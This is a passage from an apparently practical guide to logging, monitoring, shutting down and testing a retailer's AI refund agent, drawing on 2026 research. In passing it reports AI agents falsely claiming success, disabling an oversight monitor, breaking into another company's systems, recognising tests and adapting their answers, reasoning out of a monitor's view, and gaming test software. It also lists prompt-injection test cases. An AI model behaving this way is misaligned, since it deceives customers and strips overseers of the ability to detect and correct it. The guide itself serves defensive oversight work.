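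The version numbers are useful only if the retailer can look up what they refer to. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe an invented bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The customer complains months later. The bank's staff need to know which model, prompts and settings were live on the day of the conversation and who had approved them, but in many companies that information is scattered across configuration files and email threads. Ojewale and colleagues would give every prompt, tool description and safety rule a version number, and record approvals and waivers in the same trail as the technical events. The retailer would then add a separate entry each time someone changes the agent. For example, an entry might record that version 31 of the instructions replaced version 30 on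 1 December, and that the head of refund software approved the change.

### Five requirements for an audit record

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most precise account of what an audit record must contain. It starts from the five parts of the verdict an auditor wants to reach: what the agent did, in what circumstances, whether it complied with a stated rule, who was responsible, and how well protected the evidence is. It derives a requirement from each part and provides two measures for each requirement.

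Two measures describe how well an agent's actions can be recovered from a record. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and fidelity is the average share of necessary fields kept for those actions. Suppose an auditor needs five fields to reconstruct a payment, and the log includes every payment but keeps only the time and the tool's name. Coverage is 100%, but fidelity is 2 out of 5, or 40%, and the auditor can't reconstruct any of the payments from the log.

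An agent's run includes phases such as retries, approvals and handovers. To measure how much of the whole run a record covers, Nian and colleagues calculate the share of phases it captures and the total length of those it misses. They need both figures because a record that captures 90% of phases might be missing one step or a thousand.

For a policy to be checkable, a program must be able to work out from the record whether the agent complied. The main measure is the share of rules that meet this requirement.

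To attribute an action, the record must link it to its whole delegation chain. A partial chain gets no credit in the main measure. For example, if the log includes the payment agent but not the refund agent that gave it the task, the payment counts as unattributed.

Integrity is the record's protection against alteration, which Nian and colleagues rate from 0 to 3. The other four requirements depend on it, because even a complete record is of little use if someone could have rewritten it.

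A run counts as auditable only if it meets a minimum on every requirement, so excellent coverage can't compensate for an unprotected log. Nian and colleagues leave the minimums to each deployer and offer no method for choosing them. For the refund agent, it makes sense to require 100% coverage of payments, because any payment missing from the log may be the one in dispute.

The retailer needs an independent count to measure the log's coverage, because the log doesn't show which entries are missing. If the payment provider's statement lists 1,640 refunds for a day and the log contains 1,637, coverage is 99.8% and the three missing refunds need an explanation. This comparison takes little effort, and staff can run it every night.

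Nian and colleagues compared earlier tools and frameworks with their five requirements and found none that met them all. Only two protected their records against tampering. The researchers argue informally that exactly five requirements suffice, and acknowledge that future agents may need others.

### How one missing field defeats a rule

Checking a record against a rule can show that the agent complied, show that it broke the rule, or leave the question unresolved. Nian and colleagues prove a proposition about when a record can't settle the question.

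To check a rule, an auditor gathers all the steps that could supply evidence and combines the fields recorded for them. The auditor can decide the rule only if the combined set includes every field the rule requires. If a required field is missing from every relevant step, the rule is undecidable, and recording more events that lack the same field doesn't help. The proof takes only a few lines, and Nian and colleagues say the result isn't deep.

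The retailer requires prior approval for refunds above 200 euros. To check whether a refund followed this rule, an auditor needs the amount, the time of payment, the approval decision and the time of that decision. A log might record every model call and payment in full but contain no approval events, perhaps because reviewers approve refunds in a separate chat channel. The amount alone would still show that the rule doesn't apply to the 1,900 smaller requests. For the 100 larger ones, the auditor couldn't tell whether reviewers had approved every payment or none.

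The approval record has to include the time and the amount, so a field that reads "approved: yes" isn't enough. The rule requires *prior* approval, and without a time the auditor can't rule out that someone approved the refund afterwards to complete the file. Without the amount, a reviewer might have approved 24 euros before the agent paid 240.

A missing log entry is also ambiguous. If a payment has no recorded approval, either nobody approved it or the software failed to record the approval. Nian and colleagues treat this as an open problem and suggest explicitly marking the start and end of each phase. At the refund desk, the payment system could log "approval required" or "approval not required" for every request. A payment marked "approval required" with no decision after it would then indicate a breach or a fault, and staff should investigate in either case.

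The retailer should find these gaps before release, because later analysis cannot restore a field that was never recorded. It can write down each rule, list the fields needed to test it, and check that the log contains them. This works only for rules that a program can test. No log format can establish whether the coffee machine really leaked, or whether the agent followed a rule such as "treat customers fairly". Nian and colleagues exclude such rules from their framework.

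### Making alterations visible

An employee who let a 240-euro refund through without approval has a motive to change the recorded amount to 190 euros. The retailer can make such changes harder in stages, which correspond to the levels of Nian and colleagues' scale. A log that anyone with access can edit is at level 0.

Append-only storage, at level 1, accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to edit or delete old ones. Its weakness is that everyone has to trust the storage system and its administrators. If an administrator replaces the whole store with an edited copy, no one can detect the change from the entries alone.

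Hash chaining, at level 2, deals with part of that weakness. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, and changed text almost certainly produces a different one. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's fingerprint from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint, so each fingerprint depends on every earlier entry.

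A toy version, simple enough to work out by hand, multiplies the previous fingerprint by 3, adds the refund in euros, and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from 0.

| Entry | Original refund | Original fingerprint | Refund after tampering | Correct fingerprint after tampering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 35 | 3 × 0 + 35 = 35, keep 35 | 35 | 35 |
| 2 | 240 | 3 × 35 + 240 = 345, keep 45 | 190 | 3 × 35 + 190 = 295, keep 95 |
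| 3 | 80 | 3 × 45 + 80 = 215, keep 15 | 80 | 3 × 95 + 80 = 365, keep 65 |

If the employee changes only the amount in entry 2, an auditor who recalculates that entry's fingerprint gets 95, but the log has 45. If the employee also changes the 45 to 95, entry 3's fingerprint should now be 65, but the log has 15. To hide the change, the employee therefore has to rewrite every later entry.

The toy rule is easy to fool because changing 240 to 340 would leave the last two digits at 45. Real hash functions, such as the widely used SHA-256, produce far longer fingerprints and make such matches infeasible to find.

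But a computer can quickly rewrite every later entry to make the chain consistent again, so a hash chain protects the retailer only if someone else keeps a copy of a recent fingerprint where the employee can't alter it. The retailer could send the latest fingerprint to its external auditor every evening. If the auditor's copy ends in 15 and the log's fingerprint for the same entry now ends in 65, someone has changed the log.

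Digital signatures, at level 3, make the forgery itself much harder. The signing software signs each entry's fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but creating one requires the secret key. The employee can still calculate 95 and 65 but can't sign them. This protection fails if the employee can access the secret key, so the retailer should keep the key on a system that neither the agent nor the log's administrators control.

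Even then, someone who deletes the most recent entries leaves a shorter chain with valid signatures, which is one reason to keep sending fingerprints to the auditor. A signature also preserves any error in the entry, such as when faulty software pays 240 euros but records 190. Nian and colleagues point out that signing an old log protects it only from that day on, because someone may have altered it earlier.

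### What it costs to check and record every call

One objection to these measures is that they would slow the agent down. Nian and colleagues respond by citing tests of Aegis, a program that some of them helped develop. Aegis sits between the model and its tools. It reads the arguments of each tool call, looks for signs of risk, applies the deployer's rules, and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record of each decision.

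Across 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. The coffee-machine run has three tool calls, so the total delay would be about 25 milliseconds, which no customer would notice.

The false alarms would be more noticeable. Aegis wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. If the retailer's agent handles 2,000 requests a day and makes three tool calls for each, the same rate would produce 72 false alarms a day, nearly as many as the 100 refunds that already need approval. The real figure could be quite different. With only six false alarms in the test, chance alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.4% to 2.6%. The test also used database queries, file reads and similar requests, and refund emails full of complaints about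 dangerous appliances might trigger more alarms or fewer.

Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in the test, but the researchers chose those attacks, and an attacker who knew how the program worked would try others. The speed result is more convincing because it depends less on which calls the researchers chose. Nobody outside the group has repeated the tests, and Nian and colleagues haven't yet done a complete audit of a live system.

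They also argue that most agents today are far from auditable. They scanned six well-known open-source projects with another of their tools and got 617 security findings, 64% of which concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. This evidence is indirect, because a security flaw isn't a gap in a log. The count may also be too high. When they ran a later version of the tool on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as probable false alarms.

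### When the log is missing

If the retailer loses a trace, it can reconstruct part of what happened from other systems. The payment provider's statement would still show 240 euros going to the customer's card, and the mail system would have the email. Neither would contain the reviewer's decision or the version of the policy that the agent had.

Nian and colleagues describe a method for identifying which agent wrote each passage of a joint text, even without a log. It slightly shifts a model's choice of words in a pattern specific to each agent, which an auditor with the right key can detect. In tests with teams of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent.

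The method did much worse when the researchers removed every agent identifier. It then scored between 21.5% and 24.5% at naming the agent, while rival methods scored at most 4.2%. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, although the rivals' low scores suggest that the test was harder than a simple guess. Either way, the method's score is too low to justify blaming anyone.

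The method also requires someone to build the pattern into the model's output beforehand, which a retailer that buys its model can't easily do. It identifies only who wrote a text, so it can't repair an altered record or show whether a payment followed the rules. Nian and colleagues accept that it doesn't replace good logging.

### Full content or summaries

Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, a team can leave prompts and outputs out of the trace, store them in it, or keep them in separate storage and put only a reference in the trace. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for live systems where the data is sensitive or bulky.

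Cost is unlikely to be the deciding factor for the retailer. If a run has 12 entries of 5 kilobytes each, a day's records take up 120 megabytes and a year's about 44 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. Agents that work for hours or handle video can produce much larger records, so cost may matter more for them.

Summaries are shorter than the original records and contain less personal data, but if a model writes them, its mistakes enter the evidence, and an investigator can't check them once the originals are gone. The retailer should keep the exact arguments and results of every tool call the refund agent makes, along with exactly what the reviewer saw. The customer's message can be stored separately. Summaries are fine as an aid to reading, provided they link to the originals.

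### Personal data and secrets

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that thorough audit records can conflict with data-protection laws such as the EU's GDPR, which require companies to collect no more personal data than they need. A customer complaining about a coffee machine, for example, may mention an illness or type in a card number. Nian and colleagues suggest redacting records and restricting access to them, but don't establish which techniques keep a record good enough for an audit.

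Hash chaining makes the conflict worse. If a customer has the right to have a message deleted, deleting it from the chain breaks every fingerprint that follows. The retailer can avoid this by storing the message separately and putting only its fingerprint in the chain, which can still be verified after the message is deleted. However, someone could guess a short message or a phone number and check whether its fingerprint matches. The usual defence is to add a long random number to the message before calculating the fingerprint, then delete the number along with the message.

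The log should contain the delegation's reference number and never the credential itself, because anyone who copied a working credential could use it to pay refunds. Software should filter out credentials and card numbers before it writes an entry, since there is no clean way to remove them from an append-only log later.

### How long to keep records

OpenTelemetry's conventions don't set a retention period, and Wang notes that the operator decides how long to keep the records. The AI Act sets a minimum of six months for high-risk systems. This agent isn't one, and six months may be too short for it. Consumers in the EU have at least two years to claim for faulty goods, so the customer could report another leak long after six months, and the retailer would want to know what it had already paid.

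One solution is to keep different parts of the record for different periods. The retailer might delete customers' messages and full model inputs after six months, unless a dispute is open, and keep the payment entry, the approval and the version numbers for as long as claims and accounting rules require. But an investigator looking at a year-old refund could then establish that someone approved it, not whether the customer's story was believable. The accountable owner should choose the periods with a lawyer and put them in writing, because otherwise the storage system's default setting will apply.

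### Access to the store

Different people need different parts of the record. Engineers mostly need timings, errors and version numbers, which they can get without reading customers' messages. A complaints adviser needs everything about one case, while an auditor needs to search all cases. The head of customer service should be able to read the record of any refund she answers for, but not alter or delete it. The retailer should also log who opens customers' messages, because stored complaints and addresses attract snoopers.

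The agent should have no access to the store, because it could delete evidence if someone asked it to, as in the firewall-log case in the Australian guidance. It is safest if the agent doesn't write the important entries either. The payment system should record the payment, and the approval software should record the approval, so that a manipulated model can't omit or falsify them.

If the record store is unavailable, the retailer should hold payments until it is back, because the control is meant to prevent payments without a record. An hour's outage would delay about 83 requests. The payment system should write the request (step 7) before it sends any money. If it crashes halfway, staff will find a request without a result and can check with the payment provider before anyone tries again.

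### Signs of a poor record

A quick way to judge a record is to pick a refund from three months ago and ask someone outside the engineering team to reconstruct it. Several other signs are visible without a test:

- The payment provider's statement lists refunds that don't appear in the log.
- Entries give the tool's name without the amount or the order.
- A month's log contains no timeouts, refusals or rejected approvals. At 2,000 requests a day, it is more likely that the software isn't recording them than that they never happened.
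- Reviewers approve refunds by chat or email, and nobody copies the decisions into the trace.
- Some payments appear to come before their approvals. This may be a breach, but it can also mean that the clocks on two systems disagree, and then no rule about order is checkable.
- Nobody can find the instructions that the agent had on a given date.
- The agent and an employee use the same login.
- The engineers who maintain the agent can also delete its log.
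- The entries have fingerprints and signatures, but nobody has ever verified them.

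## Watching running agents and stopping them

The retailer can use its records to stop a bad run within minutes, as well as to settle disputes, but only if software checks the entries as they arrive and flags the runs that need attention.

### Fixed rules and slow changes

The cheapest monitor is a program that compares each new entry with fixed rules. Suppose the refund agent normally pays out about 4,000 euros an hour. The retailer could start with these rules:

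| The program raises an alarm when | Possible cause |
| --- | --- |
| The agent pays more than 8,000 euros in an hour | A flood of fraudulent claims |
| The agent requests a tool it doesn't normally use | A manipulated model or a configuration mistake |
| The same tool call fails three times in one run | An outage, with a risk of double payment |
| The agent reads one customer's order and then emails another customer | A leak of personal data |
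| An email promises a refund that the payment system has no record of | The agent claims to have done something it hasn't |

The last problem, a false claim of success, is common. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) analysed 9,876 simulated customer-service runs. In airline and retail tasks, just under half of the failed runs ended with such a claim, for example a message that a refund had gone through. In telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, the figure was 3%, though other differences between the tasks may explain some of the gap. The retailer can catch these false claims without AI by comparing each email with the payment system.

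Fixed rules catch only what somebody anticipated, so a fraudster who knows about the 200-euro limit can claim 199. They also miss slow changes. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses an older statistical method called CUSUM (cumulative sum), which adds up small deviations until the total is too large to attribute to chance.

The retailer could apply it to the number of refunds paid per 100 requests, which is normally 82. After each batch of 100, the program adds the number paid, subtracts 85, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. If the agent pays 87, 88, 86 and 89 refunds in four batches, the total rises to 2, 5, 6 and then 10. An alarm set at 10 would alert staff to the change in just under five hours, while a fixed rule of 90 per batch would have missed it. Chance alone would set off this alarm roughly once every week or two. The alarm doesn't identify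 the cause, which could be a fraud tip spreading online or a batch of coffee machines that actually leak.

### Using a model to read traces

A model can detect things that no rule covers, such as instructions to the agent in a customer's complaint. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes it as typical for one advanced AI agent to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning.

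But the confident wording that misleads the customer can also mislead the monitoring model. Advani tested how well five models could judge whether runs had succeeded. The best one found only 13% of the false claims of success when it flagged the 10% of runs that looked most suspicious. A simple program trained on word patterns found 72% at the same flag rate and took about a millisecond per run instead of four seconds, though half of its flags were false alarms. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better. The program also did much worse when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, so the retailer would need to train it on 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome from its own refund desk.

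Having a capable model check every action is also expensive. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) reduce the cost in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* by using cheap rules to choose which actions a model examines. Some rules match a single action, such as a file deletion. Others match a sequence, such as an agent reading sensitive data and then sending something outside the company.

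When a rule matches, the auditing model receives the task, the agent's recent steps and the reason for the check. It labels the action benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious label or three suspicious ones flag the run, and the system can then block the action and shut down the agent.

Another model writes the rules and the auditor's instructions. It starts with one broad rule, studies the mistakes on practice runs and proposes revisions. The system keeps a revision only if it improves this score:

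score = catch rate − false alarm rate − 0.1 × (tokens used ÷ tokens used at the start)

The catch rate is the share of harmful runs the monitor flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless runs it flags. Tokens are the pieces of text that providers charge for. Five rounds of revision raised the score on the practice runs from 0.325 to 0.829. Zhang and colleagues then tested the system on 149 recorded runs of workplace tasks it hadn't seen, 81 of them harmful.

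| Method | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Model checks per run | Tokens per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model checks every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Starting rule and instructions | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Revised rules and instructions | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The revised system used 69% fewer tokens than checking everything and missed seven more harmful runs. It missed some of those because the log identified browser clicks by element number, so the rules couldn't tell which button the agent had pressed.

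The catch rate looks inflated because the researchers counted refusals as detections when the auditing model's provider rejected requests over harmful material in the traces. Without those refusals, the system would have caught at least 55.6%. This is a minimum because auditing stopped at each refusal. The false alarm rate is also unstable, reaching 24.2% on a separate set of runs. The test also left out runs on which the benchmark's two labels disagreed, which were probably harder to judge.

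At the refund desk, a false alarm rate of 5.9% would mean about 118 false alarms a day. If each takes ten minutes to review and staff cost 30 euros an hour, the reviews would cost about 590 euros a day. The tokens would cost about 58 euros at an assumed price of 2 euros per million, so the retailer should worry more about false alarms than about tokens.

The scoring formula should also change, because it gives a percentage point of catch rate the same weight as a point of false alarm rate. If 1 run in 1,000 is harmful and there are 2,000 runs a day, raising the catch rate by one point catches one more harmful run every 50 days, while raising the false alarm rate by one point adds 20 false alarms every day.

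*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) warns against comparing percentages with different denominators. The 1.2% false alarm rate for Aegis, for example, was a share of tool calls, while the 5.9% here is a share of runs.

### Twenty-two alarms a day

Suppose 2 of the retailer's 2,000 daily runs are harmful because someone has manipulated the agent into paying them or leaking data. A monitor with a 90% catch rate flags an average of 1.8 harmful runs a day. If its false alarm rate is 1%, it also flags about 20 of the 1,998 harmless runs. Staff get about 22 alarms a day, and fewer than 2 of them are real.

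These would be excellent rates for a monitor, but 92% of its alarms would still be false because harmless runs outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1.

The retailer can usually miss less harm by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse, by changing the threshold at which the monitor flags a run. The next table assumes three possible thresholds and ten minutes of review per alarm.

| Catch rate | False alarm rate | Alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Review time a day | Harmful runs missed a year |
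| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 0.2% | 5.4 | 1.4 | 0.9 hours | 219 |
| 90% | 1% | 21.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 hours | 73 |
| 99% | 5% | 101.9 | 2.0 | 17 hours | 7 |

Raising the catch rate from 70% to 90% costs about 205 euros in staff time for each additional harmful run caught. Raising it from 90% to 99% costs about 2,200 euros for each. If a typical harmful run costs the retailer 240 euros, the first increase is only just worth paying for and the second isn't. The calculation would change if one harmful run could expose thousands of customers' addresses.

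At 90%, the review work takes about half of one person's day, but the alarms arrive at all hours. The retailer either pays for night cover or lets the monitor pause flagged runs until the morning, which could delay about 20 honest customers a day.

Reviewers should start with the cases that have the largest expected loss. A 900-euro refund with a 5% chance of fraud (an expected loss of 45 euros) should come before a 30-euro refund with a 40% chance (12 euros). Software should also group related alarms, so ten claims with the same delivery address become one case.

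It is safer to have another model sort the queue of alarms and leave the closing to people than to let the model close false alarms itself. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested letting a model close computer-security alerts. The model closed about 90% of the false ones, but it also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts that showed it a real attack. At those rates, the retailer would have about three alarms a day left to read, but its overall catch rate would fall from 90% to around 50%.

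OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer chain of checks for the company's own agents. It starts with probes that read signals inside the model, followed by a model reviewer, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and finally people. A retailer that buys its model usually can't install probes, but it can still pass doubtful cases to slower, more careful checks.

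A monitor can watch many agent runs and raise few alarms. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in March 2026 that an earlier OpenAI monitor had raised about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months from tens of millions of coding runs, and many of those alerts came from deliberate tests. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported themselves, but no one knows how many cases both they and the monitor missed.

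### Testing the monitor

The retailer can't measure its monitor's catch rate with spot checks. If the monitor misses one harmful run every five days and staff read 50 unflagged runs a day, they will find a missed one about once every 200 days. The retailer should instead test the monitor on traces that staff know to be harmful. If it flags 18 of 20, the true catch rate for cases like these is probably between 68% and 99%, so the retailer should keep adding examples to narrow that range.

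Staff also need to know when the monitor stops working. In July, agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. Henry (2026) recounts in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that OpenAI concluded its reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day earlier if it had been running there. The retailer's monitor should send a signal every minute, and a missing signal should raise an alarm. Rao (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* that OpenAI's agents have disabled a monitor, so the retailer's agent must have no access to the one watching it.

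Tests of the agent itself can also mislead, because a model that recognises a test may give the answers testers expect and then behave differently with real customers. OpenAI reports that its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Few alarms during a trial are therefore weak evidence that there will be few after release. Realistic orders and tool responses make a test harder to recognise, but the retailer still has to monitor live runs.

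### What written reasoning adds

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, although some providers pass on only a summary. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that this text gives monitors a chance to spot an intention to misbehave, while accepting that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. For example, the payment of 240 euros looks the same whether the model judged the leak to be a fault or followed an instruction in the customer's message, but the reasoning might mention that instruction.

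But this text has the same weakness as the stated reason in the payment record, because the model writes both. In Advani's study, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which had the highest share of false success claims, wrote long explanations of why an action should have worked without checking whether it had.

Models can also reason for longer without writing anything down, which leaves a monitor with less to read. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, AISI found that, without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

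AISI finds that several of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind this finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. Models also sometimes behave differently when monitored. AISI still considers monitoring useful. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI likewise expects written reasoning to become a poorer guide as models grow more capable, though the paper relies on indirect measures.

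Suspicious reasoning should still raise an alarm, but the retailer should never close an alarm because the reasoning looks innocent. The decline AISI describes probably matters less for agents that handle refunds than for agents that write and run their own code, because every refund has to pass through a payment system that the retailer controls.

### Five ways to stop an agent

When an alarm turns out to be real, the retailer needs several ways to stop the agent, because shutting everything down over one doubtful email would leave thousands of customers waiting. The table uses "fleet" to mean all running copies of the agent.

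| Measure | Who may use it | Target time | Half-finished actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause one run | The monitor or any customer service adviser | Seconds | The run halts before its next tool call, and staff finish or cancel the case |
| Disable one tool | The owner of the decisions made with it, or the deputy | One minute | Calls already under way finish, and new ones wait for staff |
| Revoke credentials | The security officer on duty or the head of customer service | One minute | Later calls fail, perhaps between the payment and the email, so staff check every open run |
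| Roll back to an earlier version | The head of refund software or the lead engineer | One hour | Staff take over open runs and correct past mistakes separately |
| Shut down the fleet | The head of customer service or the duty manager | Five minutes | Staff compare every open run with the payment provider's records |

Pausing a run depends on the software that operates the agent. If an attacker controls that software, revoking credentials is more reliable, because the payment system then rejects the agent's requests.

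Disabling one tool is often the least disruptive choice, but it can have side effects. If the duty manager turns off payments and leaves email on, the agent may keep promising refunds that nobody sends. The retailer should switch the agent to a fixed message about delays when it turns off payments.

People can't respond in seconds, so the payment system has to limit the damage until they do. If it holds all payments beyond 8,000 euros in any hour, instead of just raising an alarm, a 20-minute delay can't cost more than that. The retailer could also wait an hour before sending each refund. Card refunds often take days to arrive, so few customers would notice, and staff could cancel a bad refund during that hour. Both measures fit the advice of the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

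*TrajAD* (2026) describes a monitor that halts a run before the next step and returns the agent to the step where the error occurred, so the task doesn't have to be restarted. This works if the agent misread an order, but it can't undo a payment or an email that has already been sent. Staff then have to ask for the money back or send a correction.

The retailer also needs a plan for handling requests while the agent is stopped. At four minutes each, a day's 2,000 requests would fill 19 seven-hour shifts. A duty manager without enough staff to cover them will hesitate to stop the agent. The plan could have conventional software refund unopened goods returned within 30 days, while staff handle urgent cases and the rest wait.

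The retailer should set the conditions for restarting an agent before any emergency. After agents took unsanctioned actions against real people during a cyber-security test, AISI paused its highest-risk tests of this kind. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests before resuming most of them. The retailer could similarly limit the repaired agent to 100 requests on its first day back and have staff check them all.

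Staff need to rehearse these procedures before the retailer can depend on them. Every three months, the retailer could send a false emergency alarm and measure how long it takes for payments to stop, with at least one drill a year at night. Suppose the alarm sounds at 02:00. The duty manager opens it at 02:11, finds that her login has expired, and disables payments at 02:19. The last refund goes out at 02:20. At its usual pace, the agent would have handled about 28 requests in those 20 minutes. The retailer now knows to renew the login before a real attack.

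## Testing performance against a standard, before and after release

Monitoring can stop a bad run, but the retailer can't infer from a month without alarms how often the agent decides refunds correctly. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer may give up, and nothing in the log will look unusual. To measure the error rate, the retailer has to compare many decisions with the right answers. It first has to decide what those answers are and how many mistakes it will tolerate.

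### Writing the standard

*Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who evaluate AI products often confuse what they want to assess, how to measure it and what result is good enough. For example, "The refund agent must be accurate" names something to assess but includes no measurement or threshold. "At least 98%" is a threshold, but nobody can apply it without knowing what the percentage measures.

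The retailer's standard could look like this:

| Requirement | Measurement | Threshold | If the agent misses it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decides as the policy requires | Testers compare 1,000 decisions with agreed answers | At most 29 wrong | It stays out of service |
| Never pays the wrong person, pays twice or reveals one customer's data to another | Software checks the payment and mail systems after 3,000 runs | No cases | Engineers fix the cause and repeat all 3,000 runs |
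| Promises only refunds it has paid | Software compares emails with payments in 300 runs | No false promises | The agent may send only fixed texts |
| Answers promptly | Software times each run | 95% within five minutes | Staff take over slow runs |
| Costs less than staff | Finance adds up model charges and review time | Average below 50 cents a request | The owner decides within a month whether to continue |

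Forbidden actions need their own rows because an average would hide them. An agent that decides 990 of 1,000 requests correctly scores 99%, even if it also emails one customer's address to a stranger, which the retailer can't accept. The cost limit is based on what it would cost to have an employee do the work instead, which is about 2 euros for four minutes at 30 euros an hour.

The retailer should also test its own staff on some of the same requests. If staff decide 97% of them correctly, an agent that gets 98% right is an improvement, and requiring 99.9% would keep the worse service in place. Most companies seem not to make this comparison. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, only 39% of respondents with deployed agents had compared them with existing software or human work, and 26% said that no meaningful baseline existed.

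### Building the test cases

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple test cases taken from real failures, though teams often put off testing because they think they need hundreds. That is enough early on, when a change to the instructions can move the score by 20 points. Justifying a release takes more cases, so the retailer could test the agent on 1,000 requests drawn at random from the past year.

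Staff make mistakes, so their past decisions may not be the right answers. If 3% of the answers in the test set are wrong, a flawless agent will score 97% and fail a 98% standard. Two experienced employees should decide each case separately. Anthropic describes a good test as one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. If the retailer's two employees disagree about a leak on day 34, the fault is probably in the refund policy, and the head of customer service should settle the question in the policy before anyone tests the agent on it.

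The test set also has to include requests the agent should refuse. If 82 in 100 requests deserve a refund, an agent that approved every request would score 82% without reading any of them.

A random sample will contain few rare cases and perhaps no attacks, so testers have to write those. Useful ones for the refund agent include:

- a complaint that contains instructions to the agent, such as an order to ignore the 30-day limit
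- a request to send the money to a different card
- an order that the retailer has already refunded
- a payment system that sends the money but doesn't confirm it
- two customers with the same name
- ten claims for 199 euros from one address.

Testers should report results from adversarial tests separately from results on ordinary requests. A combined score would be useless as an estimate of ordinary performance, and a good result on ordinary requests would hide a weakness that attackers can exploit.

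It also helps to write several versions of the same test case. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions came in groups of four that set the same task with different names, word order or layout. When one of the 12 best models failed any question in a group, it usually failed only one, so a tester who had written a single version would probably have missed the problem. For the coffee machine, one version could put the delivery date at the end of the message, and another could change day 34 to day 29.

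On the same benchmark, the nine best models answered every version of a text question correctly, four times each, in 83% to 97% of groups. For questions with images, the range was 64% to 89%. The refund agent may therefore do well on written complaints but misjudge whether the puddle in a photograph came from the machine. Retailers that accept photographs as proof of a fault need a separate score for those cases.

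Engineers who adjust the agent's instructions until it passes a set of cases can no longer use that set to predict how the agent will do on new cases. Kelly and colleagues published about a fifth of their questions and kept the rest private. The retailer could likewise give the engineers a few hundred cases to test their changes on and have someone else keep the 1,000 release cases private.

### Checking what happened, not what the agent reported

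An agent's false claims of success can mislead testers as well as customers. Anthropic therefore distinguishes the record of a run from its outcome, which is the state of the surrounding systems when the run ends.

The retailer needs test copies of its order, payment and mail systems. After the coffee-machine case, a program would check that the payment system contains exactly one new refund, for 240 euros, to the original card, with an approval dated before the payment. The mail system should contain one new email, to the right customer, with the right amount. The program would also compare copies of the databases from before and after the test to check that nothing else changed. This comparison matters most for forbidden actions, because testers can't list every wrong thing an agent might do.

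Anthropic's example is also a refund agent. To pass the test, the agent must leave the support ticket closed and the refund processed. It must also make tool calls to check the customer's identity, pay no more than 100 dollars and send a confirmation. A model grades whether the agent showed empathy, explained the result clearly and relied on the actual policy. The run must finish within ten turns.

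It makes sense for a test to require a particular tool call for an identity check, which should happen every time. For most other steps, this requirement can fail an agent that found another acceptable route. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, and Anthropic counts this as a better solution. A retailer might well disagree if its agent used loopholes in the refund policy, so it should decide in advance whether the agent should favor the customer or the retailer in such cases.

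The test software can also be wrong. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes an Anthropic engineer who was about to report a large improvement in a new model. When he read the records of the runs, he found that the model tended to limit how many rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the test software. After he fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared. AISI warns that bugs can also make the pass rate understate an agent's abilities, by stopping it from solving tasks it is capable of. Someone at the retailer should read every failed run and perhaps 50 successful ones before anybody acts on the score.

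Reading the failures also helps teams work out what to fix. In interviews with 19 practitioners, van der Maden and colleagues found that teams collected test results but couldn't turn them into improvements, because they didn't know whether the instructions, the retrieved information or the model had caused a failure. The retailer can use its traces to sort failures by cause. If the agent decides 25 test cases wrongly and the traces show that it received an outdated policy in 12 of them, the engineers can fix almost half the errors without changing the model.

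### How many runs are enough

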